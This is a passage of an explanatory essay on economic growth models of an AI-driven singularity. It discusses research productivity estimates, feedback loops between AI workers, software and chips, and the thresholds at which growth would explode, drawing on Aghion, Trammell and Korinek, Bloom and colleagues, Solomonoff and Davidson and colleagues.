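The parameter β cancels out. When ideas are harder to find, the economy accumulates more capital during each improvement, and near the singularity the additional research exactly offsets the additional difficulty. Any positive values of β and ξ therefore produce a singularity. In particular, AI that can do every task in both sectors always produces one in this model. Trammell argues in a review that this could have been the chapter's main result, yet Aghion and colleagues never quite state it.

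The date of the singularity still depends on β and ξ. Near the singularity, output is proportional to the time left raised to the power −[1 + (1+β)/ξ]. If β is 1.5 and ξ is 0.75, an economy on this path whose output grows at 20 percent a year has about 22 years left. If machines do only a small part of research and ξ is 0.05, with the same β and growth rate, it has 255 years left.

If machines do no research, ξ is zero and there is no singularity. This is true of Aghion and colleagues' Type I example, in which technology improves at a fixed rate. Trammell observes that Type I growth doesn't require a fixed rate. With a fixed number of human researchers, technology would improve at a falling percentage rate, but its level would still rise without limit. The growth rate of output would therefore also rise without limit, so growth would still be Type I.

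### Depreciation

Machines wear out, so the capital equation should also subtract δK. This subtracts (1−α)δk from dk/dt. A loss of, say, 5 percent a year matters when capital grows by 6 percent, but hardly matters when it grows by 600 percent. Depreciation therefore delays the singularity but doesn't prevent it.

When α is below 1, depreciation cannot stop the explosion from starting. Capital can shrink only to the level at which saving replaces what wears out. That level is above zero, so research continues and technology keeps improving. While growth is slow, capital then stays close to a fixed multiple of A^(1/(1−α)), as Trammell and Korinek's short argument assumes. If γ is above 1, growth speeds up from there. The short argument therefore describes the slow early phase well, while the exponents 6, 4 and 7 describe the fast final phase of the example. The threshold is the same in both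 phases.

Depreciation matters more when γ is below 1, because growth becomes slow and stays slow. In the example with γ at 0.5, depreciation makes technology eventually rise in proportion to t instead of t², which halves its growth rate at late dates.

An exception arises when machines make all the goods. Capital then grows at the rate sA − δ, where s is the saving rate, A is the level of technology and δ is the depreciation rate. With a saving rate of 20 percent and depreciation of 5 percent, capital shrinks until A reaches 0.25. If A starts well below that level and the economy has few machines, the machines may wear out and research may stop before technology is good enough for machines to replace themselves. The exception disappears if people can still work, as in another of Trammell and Korinek's models, where people and machines are perfect substitutes in making goods. The output of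 human workers then keeps the stock of machines above zero, and as long as those machines do some research, technology eventually passes the level at which machines can replace themselves.

### Saving

The saving rate s does not appear in γ, so the threshold is the same for any constant positive rate, though a lower rate postpones the singularity. But a rate that fell towards zero fast enough would prevent it, and people who expect to be vastly richer soon have less reason to save now. Seth Benzell, who also reviewed Aghion and colleagues for The Unjournal, mainly criticized the assumption of a constant saving rate as poorly grounded in theory.

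Trammell and Korinek answer the worry with the Euler equation, the standard condition for a household that divides its income sensibly between the present and the future. It says that

growth of consumption = (interest rate − impatience)/η

where impatience is the rate at which the household discounts the future, and η measures how much it dislikes uneven consumption. If impatience is 2 percent and η is 2, an interest rate of 10 percent leads the household to let its consumption grow by 4 percent a year, and an interest rate of 50 percent leads to growth of 24 percent.

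When machines make all the goods, the interest rate equals A, the output of one unit of capital. If A grows at a constant rate, the interest rate grows exponentially and consumption must grow double-exponentially. Consumption cannot exceed output indefinitely, so output must grow at least that fast in the long run. The saving rate may fall along the way, but in this case it settles near 1/η, which is one half when η is 2.

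That calculation takes the growth of technology as given, but the reasoning extends to the full loop. Near a singularity, households expect to become rich even faster, so they save less. With machines making all the goods, β and ξ both at one half and η at 2, the saving rate approaches 37.5 percent. Because this is still a positive constant, the singularity remains. Trammell and Korinek find that such households could stop the acceleration only if η rose without limit, and quickly enough, as consumption grew. People would have to become so rich that almost no return could persuade them to postpone consumption.

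Benzell's objection is harder to dismiss when it concerns who saves. The Euler equation describes someone who already has income to save. In the models Benzell has worked on, young people save out of their wages and spend the savings in retirement. Automation shifts income from wages to capital, and so from young savers to old spenders. In some cases the fall in saving outweighs the gain in productivity, and later generations end up poorer. If nearly all income eventually went to the owners of machines, and they spent everything before they died, the young would have almost nothing to invest, however high the interest rate.

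That outcome requires owners of capital to bequeath very little. But Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that people who live mainly on capital income currently save a larger share of their income than wage earners do. If that pattern held, automation would raise the saving rate. However, today's owners are only a rough guide to an economy in which capital earns almost all income. A government could also choose to reinvest little. Benzell mentions Isaac Asimov's novel *The Caves of Steel*, in which a society has highly productive robots but stays poor because its government does not reinvest enough.

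## Falling research productivity and the parameter values

Whether the loop between AI workers and ideas is strong enough for a singularity depends on the parameter values. The most disputed parameter is β, the difficulty of new ideas. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) gives the best-known estimate of β, about 3.1 for the US economy as a whole with λ set to 1. This makes r, the returns to research, about 0.32.

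### How Bloom and colleagues measured it

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) had set out the method in a working paper with the same title. They define research productivity as the growth rate of technology divided by the number of researchers. If a million researchers once produced growth of 2 percent a year and it now takes two million to do the same, research productivity has halved.

For technology they used total factor productivity, which is output relative to the capital and labor used to produce it and corresponds to A in the goods equation. For research input they used US investment in "intellectual property products", which is mostly research and development but also includes software, books, music and films. They divided this spending by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. The result is the number of researchers the money could have hired, so a general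 rise in wages isn't counted as a rise in research.

Research effort measured this way rose 23-fold between the 1930s and 2000–2014. If research productivity had been constant, growth would have risen by the same factor. Instead, growth slowed somewhat, so research productivity fell by a factor of 41, or about 5.1 percent a year, halving roughly every 13 years.

When λ is 1, the ideas production function makes research productivity proportional to A^(−β), so β is the rate at which research productivity falls divided by the rate at which technology grows. In the 2017 figures, research productivity falls by 5.1 percent a year. With technology growing at about 1.5 percent a year, β is 5.1/1.5 = 3.4. The estimate in the published article is 3.1. With β at 3.1, each doubling of technology multiplies the researchers needed for the next 1 percent improvement by 8.6.

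Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1 for several reasons. Less able researchers earn less, so a measure based on spending should in principle already give them less weight. Duplication of work may be serious when research doubles within a year but milder when it grows gradually. Economists also don't agree on any other value. The choice has little effect on r, because a lower λ lowers the estimate of β almost in proportion.

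A more fundamental objection is that research productivity may be constant for every product even though it appears to fall in the aggregate. If the number of products grows along with the number of researchers, each product may get the same research effort as before and improve at the same rate. Bloom and colleagues tested this by studying individual crops, diseases, computer chips and firms. Among 469 US firms that they could follow over three decades, research effort per firm rose 3.8-fold on average while research productivity fell 9.2-fold. The crop estimates of β range from 7.2 for corn to −0.9 for cotton, depending on which research counts as relevant. Research productivity rose for cotton under the broader definition, but it generally fell elsewhere, so a growing number of products is unlikely to explain the aggregate decline.

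There is also disagreement about what "harder to find" means. An essay published by the OECD describes a case where constant research effort brought constant absolute gains in crop yields. If a yield of 100 rises by 1.5 a year, its growth rate is 1.5 percent at first and 1 percent by the time the yield reaches 150. Bloom and colleagues would call this falling research productivity, while others would say that nothing has become harder. This case corresponds to a β of 1 in the ideas production function. With an economy-wide β of 3.1, research productivity falls much faster, and even the absolute gains from a given research effort shrink as technology advances. The choice of label doesn't affect the singularity condition, which depends only on how much 1 percent more research eventually adds to productivity.

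### What the estimate implies for a singularity

If AI workers do all the research but people still make all the goods, so that output is proportional to AL, then γ equals r, which is 0.32, and there is no singularity. The feedback loop adds a little under half a percent to every 1 percent improvement in technology.

Capital also helps produce goods, which strengthens the loop. With α at 0.4, slightly above the usual one third, γ is 0.32/0.6 = 0.53. The loop now roughly doubles any initial improvement, but it is still about half as strong as a singularity requires.

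With r at 0.32, γ reaches 1 when α is 0.68. Erdil and Besiroglu get the same figure and take it as evidence that the explosive result is robust. In their model AI can replace labor everywhere, so the exponent on accumulable factors should be 1 by the replication argument. Even if that argument is somewhat wrong, and doubling all the machines and AI workers raises output by only 65 percent, the exponent is 0.72, which is still high enough for a singularity.

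But 0.68 is far above today's capital exponent, and an economy with an exponent only slightly above 0.68 would not reach the singularity soon. With AI workers doing all the research and λ at 1, an economy already growing at 20 percent a year on its final path would still be about 300 years from the singularity if α were 0.7, and about 59 years from it if α were 0.8.

When machines make all the goods, a high β delays the singularity, but no finite β prevents it. With λ at 1, an economy on this path that is growing 20 percent a year reaches the singularity in 15 years if β is 1 and in about 26 years if β is 3.1. Falling research productivity raises the share of goods production that machines must take over for a singularity to occur. That share is almost nothing when β is close to zero and about two thirds at the measured value.

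### Growth below the threshold

In Trammell and Korinek's example with r at one third, automating all of research but none of goods production raised the growth of technology from one third to one half of population growth. Partial automation has a smaller effect. The steady-state formula in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, in the notation used here, is

g_A = λn/(β − ξ)

where n is population growth and ξ is the capital exponent in research. With λ at 1 and β at 3, technology grows at 0.4n if ξ is one half. Capital equipment currently accounts for between 3 and 20 percent of research spending across academic science and engineering fields in the US. Taking those shares as values of ξ gives growth of 0.34n to 0.36n, so almost all of the possible gain is still to come, but the gain itself is modest.

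Growth could be much faster during the transition than in the long run. Suppose technology is growing at 1 percent a year when AI raises research input tenfold, and research input then stays constant. With λ at 1 and β at 3.1, growth jumps to 10 percent. It falls to 5 percent within about three years, by which time technology has improved by 25 percent. After 24 years, technology has doubled and growth is down to 1.2 percent. At a steady 1 percent, technology would have improved by only 27 percent over the same period.

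Research input might also keep rising for a while. If it doubled every ten months, as the stock of Nvidia's computing power has been doing, the growth rate of technology would approach 0.32 times that of research input, or about 27 percent a year. Spending alone couldn't sustain this for long. Trammell and Korinek put US spending on information processing equipment at about $0.5 trillion in an economy of $29 trillion, so it could double fewer than six times before it equaled the country's entire output. Cheaper chips would let research input grow this fast for longer, but an economy that needs people to make its goods, including chips, eventually runs short of people.

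Trammell and Korinek add that a temporary surge in research may have permanent effects. Some of the new technology would be better machines for making goods, which would raise α. Even if automating research did not push the economy past the threshold on its own, it could therefore do so by bringing forward the automation of production.

### How far to trust the estimate

An r of 0.32 depends on a measure of research that is open to several doubts. As more people go to college, the average graduate may become less able. If so, average graduate earnings understate how fast the wage of a researcher of constant ability has risen. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, allowed for this by adding 1 percentage point a year to wage growth, which lowered the economy-wide β to 2.5 and makes r 0.4. Using output per person instead of graduate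 wages gave a β of 2.6. They also compared counts of researchers in the US and other countries, which showed a similar or larger decline in research productivity.

Counting the wrong research distorts the estimate of r, whatever wages are chosen. Erdil and colleagues quote Bloom and colleagues as saying that they had to abandon many possible case studies because of this problem. One was the falling price of light. Electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all contributed to it, and nobody knew how to add up the relevant research. The same difficulty exists for the whole economy. Productivity can rise without any new ideas when workers move to better firms, and then the estimate of r is too high. Bloom and colleagues also mention that established firms may be doing more "defensive" research to protect their market position. If so, some of the additional research was not meant to advance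 technology, and the estimate of r is too low.

The most important correction for AI is for researchers' ability. As a larger share of the population goes into research, the average researcher may become less talented, so doubling the number of researchers would less than double research talent. Bloom and colleagues' wage adjustment was meant to capture this, but the economists Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu argue that it may not do so fully. Trammell and Korinek report that Ekerdt and Wu estimate r at about 3/5 after removing the effect. This is arguably the better figure for AI workers, because additional copies of the best model are as able as the first.

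At 3/5, an α of 0.4 puts the economy exactly at the threshold. If people make all the goods, there is still no singularity, but automating research raises technology growth from 0.6 to 1.5 times population growth, a much larger gain than at one third.

| Estimate | r | γ if people make all goods | γ if α = 0.4 | α needed for γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, same data refitted | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
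| Bloom and colleagues, published | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Bloom and colleagues, faster wage growth | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Ekerdt and Wu, constant ability | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

Automating research alone does not produce a singularity under any of these estimates. They differ mainly in how much of goods production must also be automated, which ranges from 40 to 75 percent.

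The lowest estimate in the table comes from Erdil and colleagues, who fitted the ideas production function, with random fluctuations added, to yearly US data from 1948 to 2014. Their best fit had λ at 1.33 and β at 5.42, with standard errors of about 0.8 and 2.5. The individual values are so uncertain because research effort and productivity both rose fairly steadily, with a correlation of 0.974. When two series grow exponentially together, the data can be used to estimate the ratio of their growth rates, which is r, but contain little information about λ and β separately. By Erdil and colleagues' rule of thumb, the 67 years of data are about as informative on the separate exponents as three uncorrelated observations would be.

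This is less of a problem for the threshold than it sounds, because only r matters when AI workers do all the research. If λ is positive, Erdil and colleagues' estimate of r is reasonably precise, at 0.25 with a standard error of 0.06. But they could not reject the hypothesis that λ is zero, in which case research input has no effect on productivity and r loses its meaning. They conclude that believing more researchers drove US productivity growth requires reasons from outside these data. One such reason is that it would be strange if research had no effect on technology, but this is a weaker basis for estimating r than the two decimal places in 0.32 suggest.

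Timing also depends on the separate values of λ and β. With λ at 0.1 and β at 0.31, r is the same as with λ at 1 and β at 3.1. But with the lower values, a tenfold rise in research input would lift growth from 1 percent to only 1.26 percent, and the first 25 percent improvement in technology would take 18 years instead of three. The surge before slow long-run growth would be barely noticeable.

### Why research productivity fell

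The analysis so far assumes that AI workers face the same β as people. Whether this is true depends on why research productivity fell, and the aggregate figures fit several explanations with very different consequences.

One possible explanation for why growth stayed flat while research effort multiplied is that research cannot speed up beyond a certain point however many people work on it at once, perhaps because experiments have to follow one another. Trammell and Korinek model this as a growth rate that rises with research input towards a fixed ceiling. Near the ceiling, λ and β are both effectively zero. On this explanation, the additional researchers contributed almost nothing, and ideas did not get harder to find. If technology grew at 1.5 percent and the ceiling were 2 percent, an unlimited number of AI researchers would add half a percentage point to growth.

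A hard limit of this kind bounds the growth rate of technology. This rules out a finite-time singularity even when machines do all the work, though output could still grow double-exponentially.

The US productivity data can't rule out such a limit, for the same reason that they can't rule out a λ of zero. In computer chess, where research input and progress are less closely correlated, Erdil and colleagues found a λ of about 0.4, clearly above zero, though one narrow field is poor evidence about the economy. Trammell and Korinek doubt that a limit on human researchers would apply unchanged to AI. Human brains can communicate with each other only slowly, whereas additional computing capital can go into one larger, well-integrated system instead of more separate ones. The limit might also rise as technology improves, as in Trammell's model of limits on parallel research.

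Another explanation is fishing-out: researchers find the easy ideas first, and the ideas that remain take more work. This is the most natural reading of a positive β, and it applies to AI as much as to people. If a new drug requires testing ten times as many compounds as its predecessor, it does so whether people or AI run the tests. If fishing-out explains the whole decline, the human β also applies to AI workers, and making them cheaper or more numerous changes R but not the exponent.

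The burden of knowledge is a problem with researchers, not with the ideas. The economist Benjamin Jones found that inventors were getting older when they got their first patent and that research teams were getting larger. As Bloom and colleagues summarize the argument, people have to learn more and more before they can push the frontier forward. Each new generation has to do this learning again, and when one person can't learn enough, several specialists have to combine what they know.

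AI workers might escape much of this burden, because all copies of a model share the same training. Trammell and Korinek mention a related model by Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, in which new technologies come from combining existing ones. If ideas get harder to find partly because a human brain can't consider large combinations at once, β could be lower for growing AI models.

How much lower β would be for AI workers is a guess, but the threshold is sensitive to it. If the burden of knowledge accounted for half of the measured 3.1 and AI workers avoided it entirely, β would be 1.55 and r would be 0.65. An α of 0.4 would then be enough for a singularity, with γ at 1.08, even without Ekerdt and Wu's correction for ability. No estimate seems to divide β between fishing-out and the burden of knowledge, so the economy-wide figure is best read as a measurement of human research that may overstate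 the difficulty for AI.

It could also understate the difficulty at higher levels of technology, because β may not be constant. Research productivity for some cancers rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s before it fell, and Bloom and colleagues suggest that in some areas ideas may get easier to find before they get harder. For the economy as a whole, the more important possibility is that the number of useful technologies is finite. Trammell and Korinek note that β must then eventually rise without bound, and technology growth must fall to zero.

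The result for fully automated goods production holds for every finite β, but it doesn't cover this case, in which the stock of ideas is finite. Technology then approaches a maximum, and output can't become infinite at a finite date. Growth may still accelerate greatly before then. Suppose machines make all the goods, the saving rate is 20 percent and A is 0.25, so that without depreciation or new ideas the economy would grow at 5 percent a year. If technology could improve tenfold before the ideas ran out, growth would climb to 50 percent a year and stay there for as long as the economy could keep building machines. Past research productivity cannot show whether the remaining improvement is tenfold or a thousandfold, because a stock of ideas that is still far from exhausted can produce the same record as an unlimited one.

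## Software and chips as further feedback loops

An AI worker consists of computing capital and software, so a laboratory can get more AI workers by buying more chips or by improving the software to run more workers on the same chips. If a better algorithm lets each chip run two AI researchers instead of one, the laboratory doubles its AI research staff as soon as it installs the algorithm, without waiting for the rest of the economy to save and build.

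### More researchers from the same chips

Let C be the stock of chips and S the efficiency of the software, measured as the number of AI researchers that one unit of chips can run. If AI does all the software research, research input is

R = CS

The ideas production function for software has the usual form, with S in place of A:

dS/dt = θ R^λ S^(1−β)

Substituting CS for R gives

dS/dt = θ C^λ S^(1+λ−β)

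With a fixed stock of chips, θC^λ is constant, and the equation becomes the power-law equation with ε = λ − β. It has a singularity if λ > β, or equivalently if r > 1. Here λ, β and r describe software research, and their values can be very different from those for the whole economy.

If research input doubles, software efficiency eventually rises by a factor of 2^r. When r is 1, that is just enough to double research input again, so growth continues at a steady rate. When r is greater than 1, each doubling raises efficiency by more than the next doubling requires, so growth accelerates. An economy in which people make all the goods has the same threshold, but it has to pay for each additional researcher.

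The time from AI taking over to the singularity is 1/[(λ−β)g0], where g0 is the growth rate of efficiency at the takeover. Suppose g0 is 100 percent a year, which is roughly the recent pace, and λ is 1. The singularity is then two years away if r is 2, six years away if r is 1.2, and about a century away if r is 1.01. Halving λ while keeping r the same doubles all these times.

Efficiency can keep growing for years even when r is below 1. With r at 0.83 and the same λ and g0, its growth rate takes about five years to fall by half. After two years, efficiency is 5 times its initial level if r is 0.83 and 11 times if r is 1.2. After five years, it is about 31 times its initial level if r is 0.83 and 47,000 times if r is 1.2.

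Ord points out that this is a labor explosion rather than an intelligence explosion, because the AI researchers become more numerous but not more intelligent. He considers it something of a lower bound, since AI could also research how to make itself more intelligent and would presumably do some of both. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, sees the same feature as a reason for doubt, because if only the total amount of research labor mattered, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of the first GPT models. Ord and Tadepalli can both be right, since more copies are enough once AI can do every part of the research but may not be while it still can't do some parts.

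### Early versions by Solomonoff and Moravec

The idea that AI could speed up the improvement of its own hardware, and that this could lead to infinity at a finite date, is four decades old. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, described it with two equations. Let N be the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines and starting at 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1, and m the yearly spending on AI. Then

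dN/dt = mx

d(ln x)/dt = aN

In the first equation, spending adds artificial computer scientists, and adds more when computing is cheaper. In the second, computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the number of computer scientists. Solomonoff assumed that a human community of size 1 doubles x every four years, which makes a equal to 0.173.

Since dx/dt is aNx and mx is dN/dt, dx/dt equals (a/m)N times dN/dt. Integrating gives x in terms of N, and putting that into the first equation leaves

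dN/dt = a(N² − 1)/2 + m

For large N the right-hand side grows as N², so there is a singularity for any positive m. If m is 1, which is enough spending to buy a second community of computer scientists in a year at the starting price, the singularity comes after about 5 years. With a tenth of that spending it comes after about 11 years, and with a hundredth after about 21. The delay grows less than proportionally as spending falls because cheaper computing soon accounts for most of the growth.

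Solomonoff guessed that, at 1985 prices, hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million, so ten thousand such machines, enough to match the community, would cost $100 billion. If computing became a thousand times cheaper over forty years, the price would drop to $100 million. If $10 million were then spent each year, the community would grow to infinity 11 years later, around 2036. Solomonoff called infinity "a bit high" but thought the community would very likely grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

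These are the same equations as in Aghion and colleagues' simplest loop, with β set to zero and λ to 1. Setting β to zero is the weak point, since the singularity disappears once β reaches 1. In an afterthought to the essay, Solomonoff suggested that a machine with n times the processing capacity would be much more than n times as productive, because its parts could communicate far better than separate people can. This implies a λ above 1, whereas most later models assume λ is at most 1.

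The roboticist Hans Moravec developed the idea further in 1999 and 2003. As Ord describes it, Moravec found that a singularity does not require chips to improve exponentially. Suppose AI designers run on the chips they design, and each generation of chips takes the same amount of thought. A chip that is four times as fast then cuts the design time to a quarter. If the first generation takes two years and the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, the design times are 2, 1/2, 2/9 years and so on, which add up to about 3.3 years. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the sum grows without bound and there is no singularity.

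This calculation counts only thinking time. A new generation of chips also needs factories and equipment, and a new AI model needs a training run. A singularity would require the time for each full loop to shrink to zero, which Ord considers highly unlikely.

### Two technologies that improve each other

Davidson and colleagues model software, chips and the rest of the economy as a single network of technologies, in which progress in one can speed up research in the others.

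Software and chips are enough to show how the model works. Let H be the computing power that a dollar buys. With a constant budget for chips, the number of AI workers is eventually proportional to S times H, so a 1 percent improvement in either software or chips raises the number of workers by 1 percent. Suppose AI does a share fS of the tasks in software research and a share fH of those in chip research, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1. Then 1 percent more AI workers eventually improve software by fS rS percent and chips by fH rH percent, where rS and rH are the returns to software and chip research.

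A feedback matrix records these effects:

| | From 1% better software | From 1% better chips |
|---|---|---|
| Further gain in software | fS rS | fS rS |
| Further gain in chips | fH rH | fH rH |

For example, let rS be 1 and rH be 5, and let AI do half of software research and 12 percent of chip research. The entries in the top row are then 0.5 and those in the bottom row 0.6. If software improves by 5 percent and chips by 6 percent, the number of AI workers rises by about 11 percent. The additional workers then improve software by a further 5.5 percent and chips by 6.6 percent. Each round of gains is 1.1 times the previous one, so growth accelerates.

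The factor of 1.1 is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix. One pass through the feedback loops multiplies improvements by this factor if they are in the right proportion to each other. It plays the same role as γ in a model with one kind of technology. Growth explodes if it is greater than 1, even if no single technology could sustain an explosion. In this example, software alone would give a factor of 0.5 and chips alone 0.6.

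The eigenvalue is a simple sum here only because software and chips both work through the number of AI workers. If better software helped only chip research and better chips helped only software research, the eigenvalue would be the square root of the product of 0.5 and 0.6, about 0.55, and growth would slow down.

### Adding the rest of the economy

A growing economy can also spend more on chips. Let fY be the share of human tasks in goods production that AI takes over, and let fA be the corresponding share in general research, which covers every technology other than software and chips. In this model α stays at its value before AI, so 1−α is labor's share of income today.

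Now suppose the number of AI workers rises by 1 percent. Goods production gets more labor, which directly raises output by (1−α)fY percent. After ordinary capital has caught up, the gain is fY percent. General technology improves by fA rA percent, which raises output by fA rA/(1−α) percent. If a constant share of output goes to chips, the budget for chips rises by the sum of these two gains. Software and chips improve by fS rS and fH rH percent, as before. The number of AI workers depends on the product of software efficiency, computing power per dollar and dollars spent, so the percentages add up, and growth is explosive if

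fY + fS rS + fH rH + fA rA/(1−α) > 1

Without the software and chip terms, this is the condition that γ exceeds 1, once the capital exponent includes the automated tasks.

Davidson and colleagues set rS at about 1, rH at 5, rA at 0.32 and labor's share at 0.6. With these values, automating 1 percent of the tasks in chip research adds five times as much to the sum as automating 1 percent of goods production or software research, and about nine times as much as automating 1 percent of general research. If AI does the same share of tasks in all four areas, the threshold is 1/(1 + 1 + 5 + 0.53), or 13 percent.

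The table gives their thresholds, and a second column repeats the calculation with half their value for chips.

| Where AI takes over tasks | Threshold if rH is 5 | Threshold if rH is 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Goods and all research | 13% | 20% |
| Software and chip research | 17% | 29% |
| Chip research only | 20% | 40% |
| Software research only | about 100% | about 100% |

Automating general research alone is never enough, because its term cannot exceed 0.53. The result is the same for the economy-wide loop without software and chips. The thresholds are so much lower here almost entirely because of the value of 5 for chips.

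Davidson, Halperin and colleagues write in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the model, that automating 8 percent of tasks everywhere would double the long-run growth rate. They stress that the 13 percent figure depends on an elasticity of substitution of 1, which rules out bottlenecks from tasks that only people can do. But they find that automating new tasks fast enough could offset such bottlenecks.

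### How soon the singularity comes

Once the threshold is crossed, the time to a singularity can still vary widely. In simulations by Davidson and colleagues, fully automating software research and automating 5 percent of tasks elsewhere leads to a singularity within 6 years. If AI does 15 percent of tasks everywhere, the singularity comes after about 16 years. If it does 20 percent, the singularity comes after about 9 years.

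The six-year case is faster than the case with 20 percent automation everywhere, even though its sum in the condition is lower (1.33 versus 1.51). This is probably because software is improving much faster than chips or general technology. A loop that relies mainly on software therefore starts at a higher speed, which outweighs the lower sum.

These dates depend on the starting growth rates. If every technology began by improving half as fast, the singularity would take twice as long, and the dates would be about 12, 32 and 18 years away. The simulation bases its starting rates on trends in AI progress, which has been unusually fast. According to Davidson and colleagues, the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. Much of that growth comes from a surge in investment, and spending on chips cannot keep growing many times faster than output. To the extent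 that the starting rates reflect this surge, the simulated dates are too early.

They could also be too late. A laboratory that automates its research may end up with far more AI researchers than it had human ones. With ten times the research input, software would at first improve ten times as fast if λ is 1, and about three times as fast if λ is 0.5. The six-year simulation starts when AI does all software research, so it excludes the time needed to reach that point.

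### The estimate for chips

The value of 5 comes from Bloom and colleagues' study of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. From the early 1970s, that number grew by about 35 percent a year, while research effort grew by about 6.8 percent a year, reaching 18 times its initial level. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of roughly 5. Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, but each percentage point of growth in research effort brought far more progress.

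Because the denominator is so small, r depends heavily on which research is counted. Progress in chips also depends on work by equipment makers, chemical companies and university physicists. If the relevant research had grown by 10 percent a year instead of 6.8, r would be 3.5, and the threshold for automation everywhere would rise from 13 to 17 percent. The number of transistors is also only a stand-in for the amount of AI computation that a dollar buys, which is the quantity used in the model.

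Even if a value of 5 is right for the past, the data cover an 18-fold rise in research effort, or about four doublings, and an explosion would extend the trend far beyond that range. Solomonoff already saw this extrapolation as the critical assumption. He noted that computing had kept getting cheaper because radically new technologies replaced one another, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and he called belief in technologies not yet discovered "a faith based on performance of the past".

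A high r for chips also does not imply a fast feedback loop. It measures the eventual response to more research, but a new chip design affects the number of AI workers only after factories have made it in large quantities, so the chip loop could be among the slowest of the four even if it is the strongest.

### Spillovers

The condition counts only effects that pass through the number of AI workers or the budget for chips. Technologies can also help each other directly. For example, better lasers help chipmakers print smaller circuits, and better simulation software helps them test designs. The general model allows for such spillovers, and each positive one raises the largest eigenvalue or leaves it unchanged, so leaving them out can make the thresholds look too high.

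But the measured returns also contain an opposite error. If lasers and simulation software were improving while Bloom and colleagues measured progress in chips, they caused some of that progress, and dividing the growth of chip performance by the growth of chip research attributes all of it to chip research. Adding spillovers to the model without lowering rH would then count their contribution twice. Which error is larger depends on how fast the other technologies keep improving. A loop confined to chip research would lose some of the outside help that raised its past returns.

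### Measuring the returns to software research

The value of rS has little effect on the threshold for automation everywhere, which would rise only from 13 to 15 percent if software research had no returns. But rS determines whether software could explode on a fixed stock of chips, and it strongly affects the six-year scenario. With full automation of software and 5 percent elsewhere, growth is still explosive if rS is 0.83, where the sum falls to 1.16, but not if rS is 0.5, where it falls to 0.83.

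The estimate of about 1 relies on work by Anson Ho and colleagues, who found that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023. This means that efficiency grew at an instantaneous rate of 99 percent a year. Tadepalli reports that Davidson and colleagues estimate that AI laboratories' headcount has grown by roughly 140 percent a year since the release of ChatGPT, which is an instantaneous rate of 88 percent. Dividing the first instantaneous rate by the second gives 1.1.

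Erdil and colleagues call this the naive method. It is exact when research input and technology have both been growing exponentially for long enough to settle into balance, but headcount at AI laboratories has not been growing at its recent rate for long. When research input starts growing faster, progress takes time to catch up, and the ratio is too low until then. The delay is short if λ is near 1 but can last many years if λ is small.

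Chess programs offer a cleaner test because their developers keep unusually good records. Erdil and colleagues compared gains in the playing strength of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, with the number of tests on Fishtest, where volunteers' computers play trial games to check proposed changes. They estimate r at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so a value slightly above 1 is still compatible with the data. However, Fishtest mainly records the number of experiments, not the number of programmers, and there may be fewer good ideas left for improving a mature chess program than for improving AI.

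Several newer estimates cover AI itself. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, uses a value for computer vision. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, give one for vision and one for language models. Tadepalli collects them and adds a new estimate:

| Source | Software | r | Range |
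|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Language models and vision | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Forethought | Vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Four of the five central values are above 1, but only one range excludes values below 1. The estimates also share some data and methods, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

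Unlike most other estimates, Tadepalli's tries to measure the cost of running a trained model rather than the cost of training it, because the number of AI workers depends on the running cost. Its main source is the price of reaching a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. Adjusted for better hardware, that price fell by a factor of 3.2 a year, a rate of 117 percent. Because this figure comes from few models over a short period, Tadepalli pools it with three measures of training efficiency and gets 92 percent. Staff at frontier laboratories grew at a rate of 86 percent, so the ratio of the pooled rate to staff growth is 1.07.

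Used alone, the four sources would give r values of about 1.4, 1.2, 1.1 and 0.1. Tadepalli finds that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether a software explosion occurs, more than knowing all the other inputs combined would.

### Software progress without more computing power

The value of 0.1 comes from a study by Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older kinds of language model with and without particular innovations. The study accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but found that only about a 2.6-fold gain was independent of scale. The other innovations save more computing power the larger the model is, so much of the measured progress appeared because laboratories were training ever larger models. If only the scale-independent part would continue on a fixed stock of chips, software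 progress alone could not come close to an explosion.

However, large efficiency gains do not seem to be confined to the largest models. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite evidence that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 within seven years. That is a rate of 94 percent a year at a fixed and modest level of performance. Researchers may still have needed large and growing amounts of computing power to discover these algorithms.

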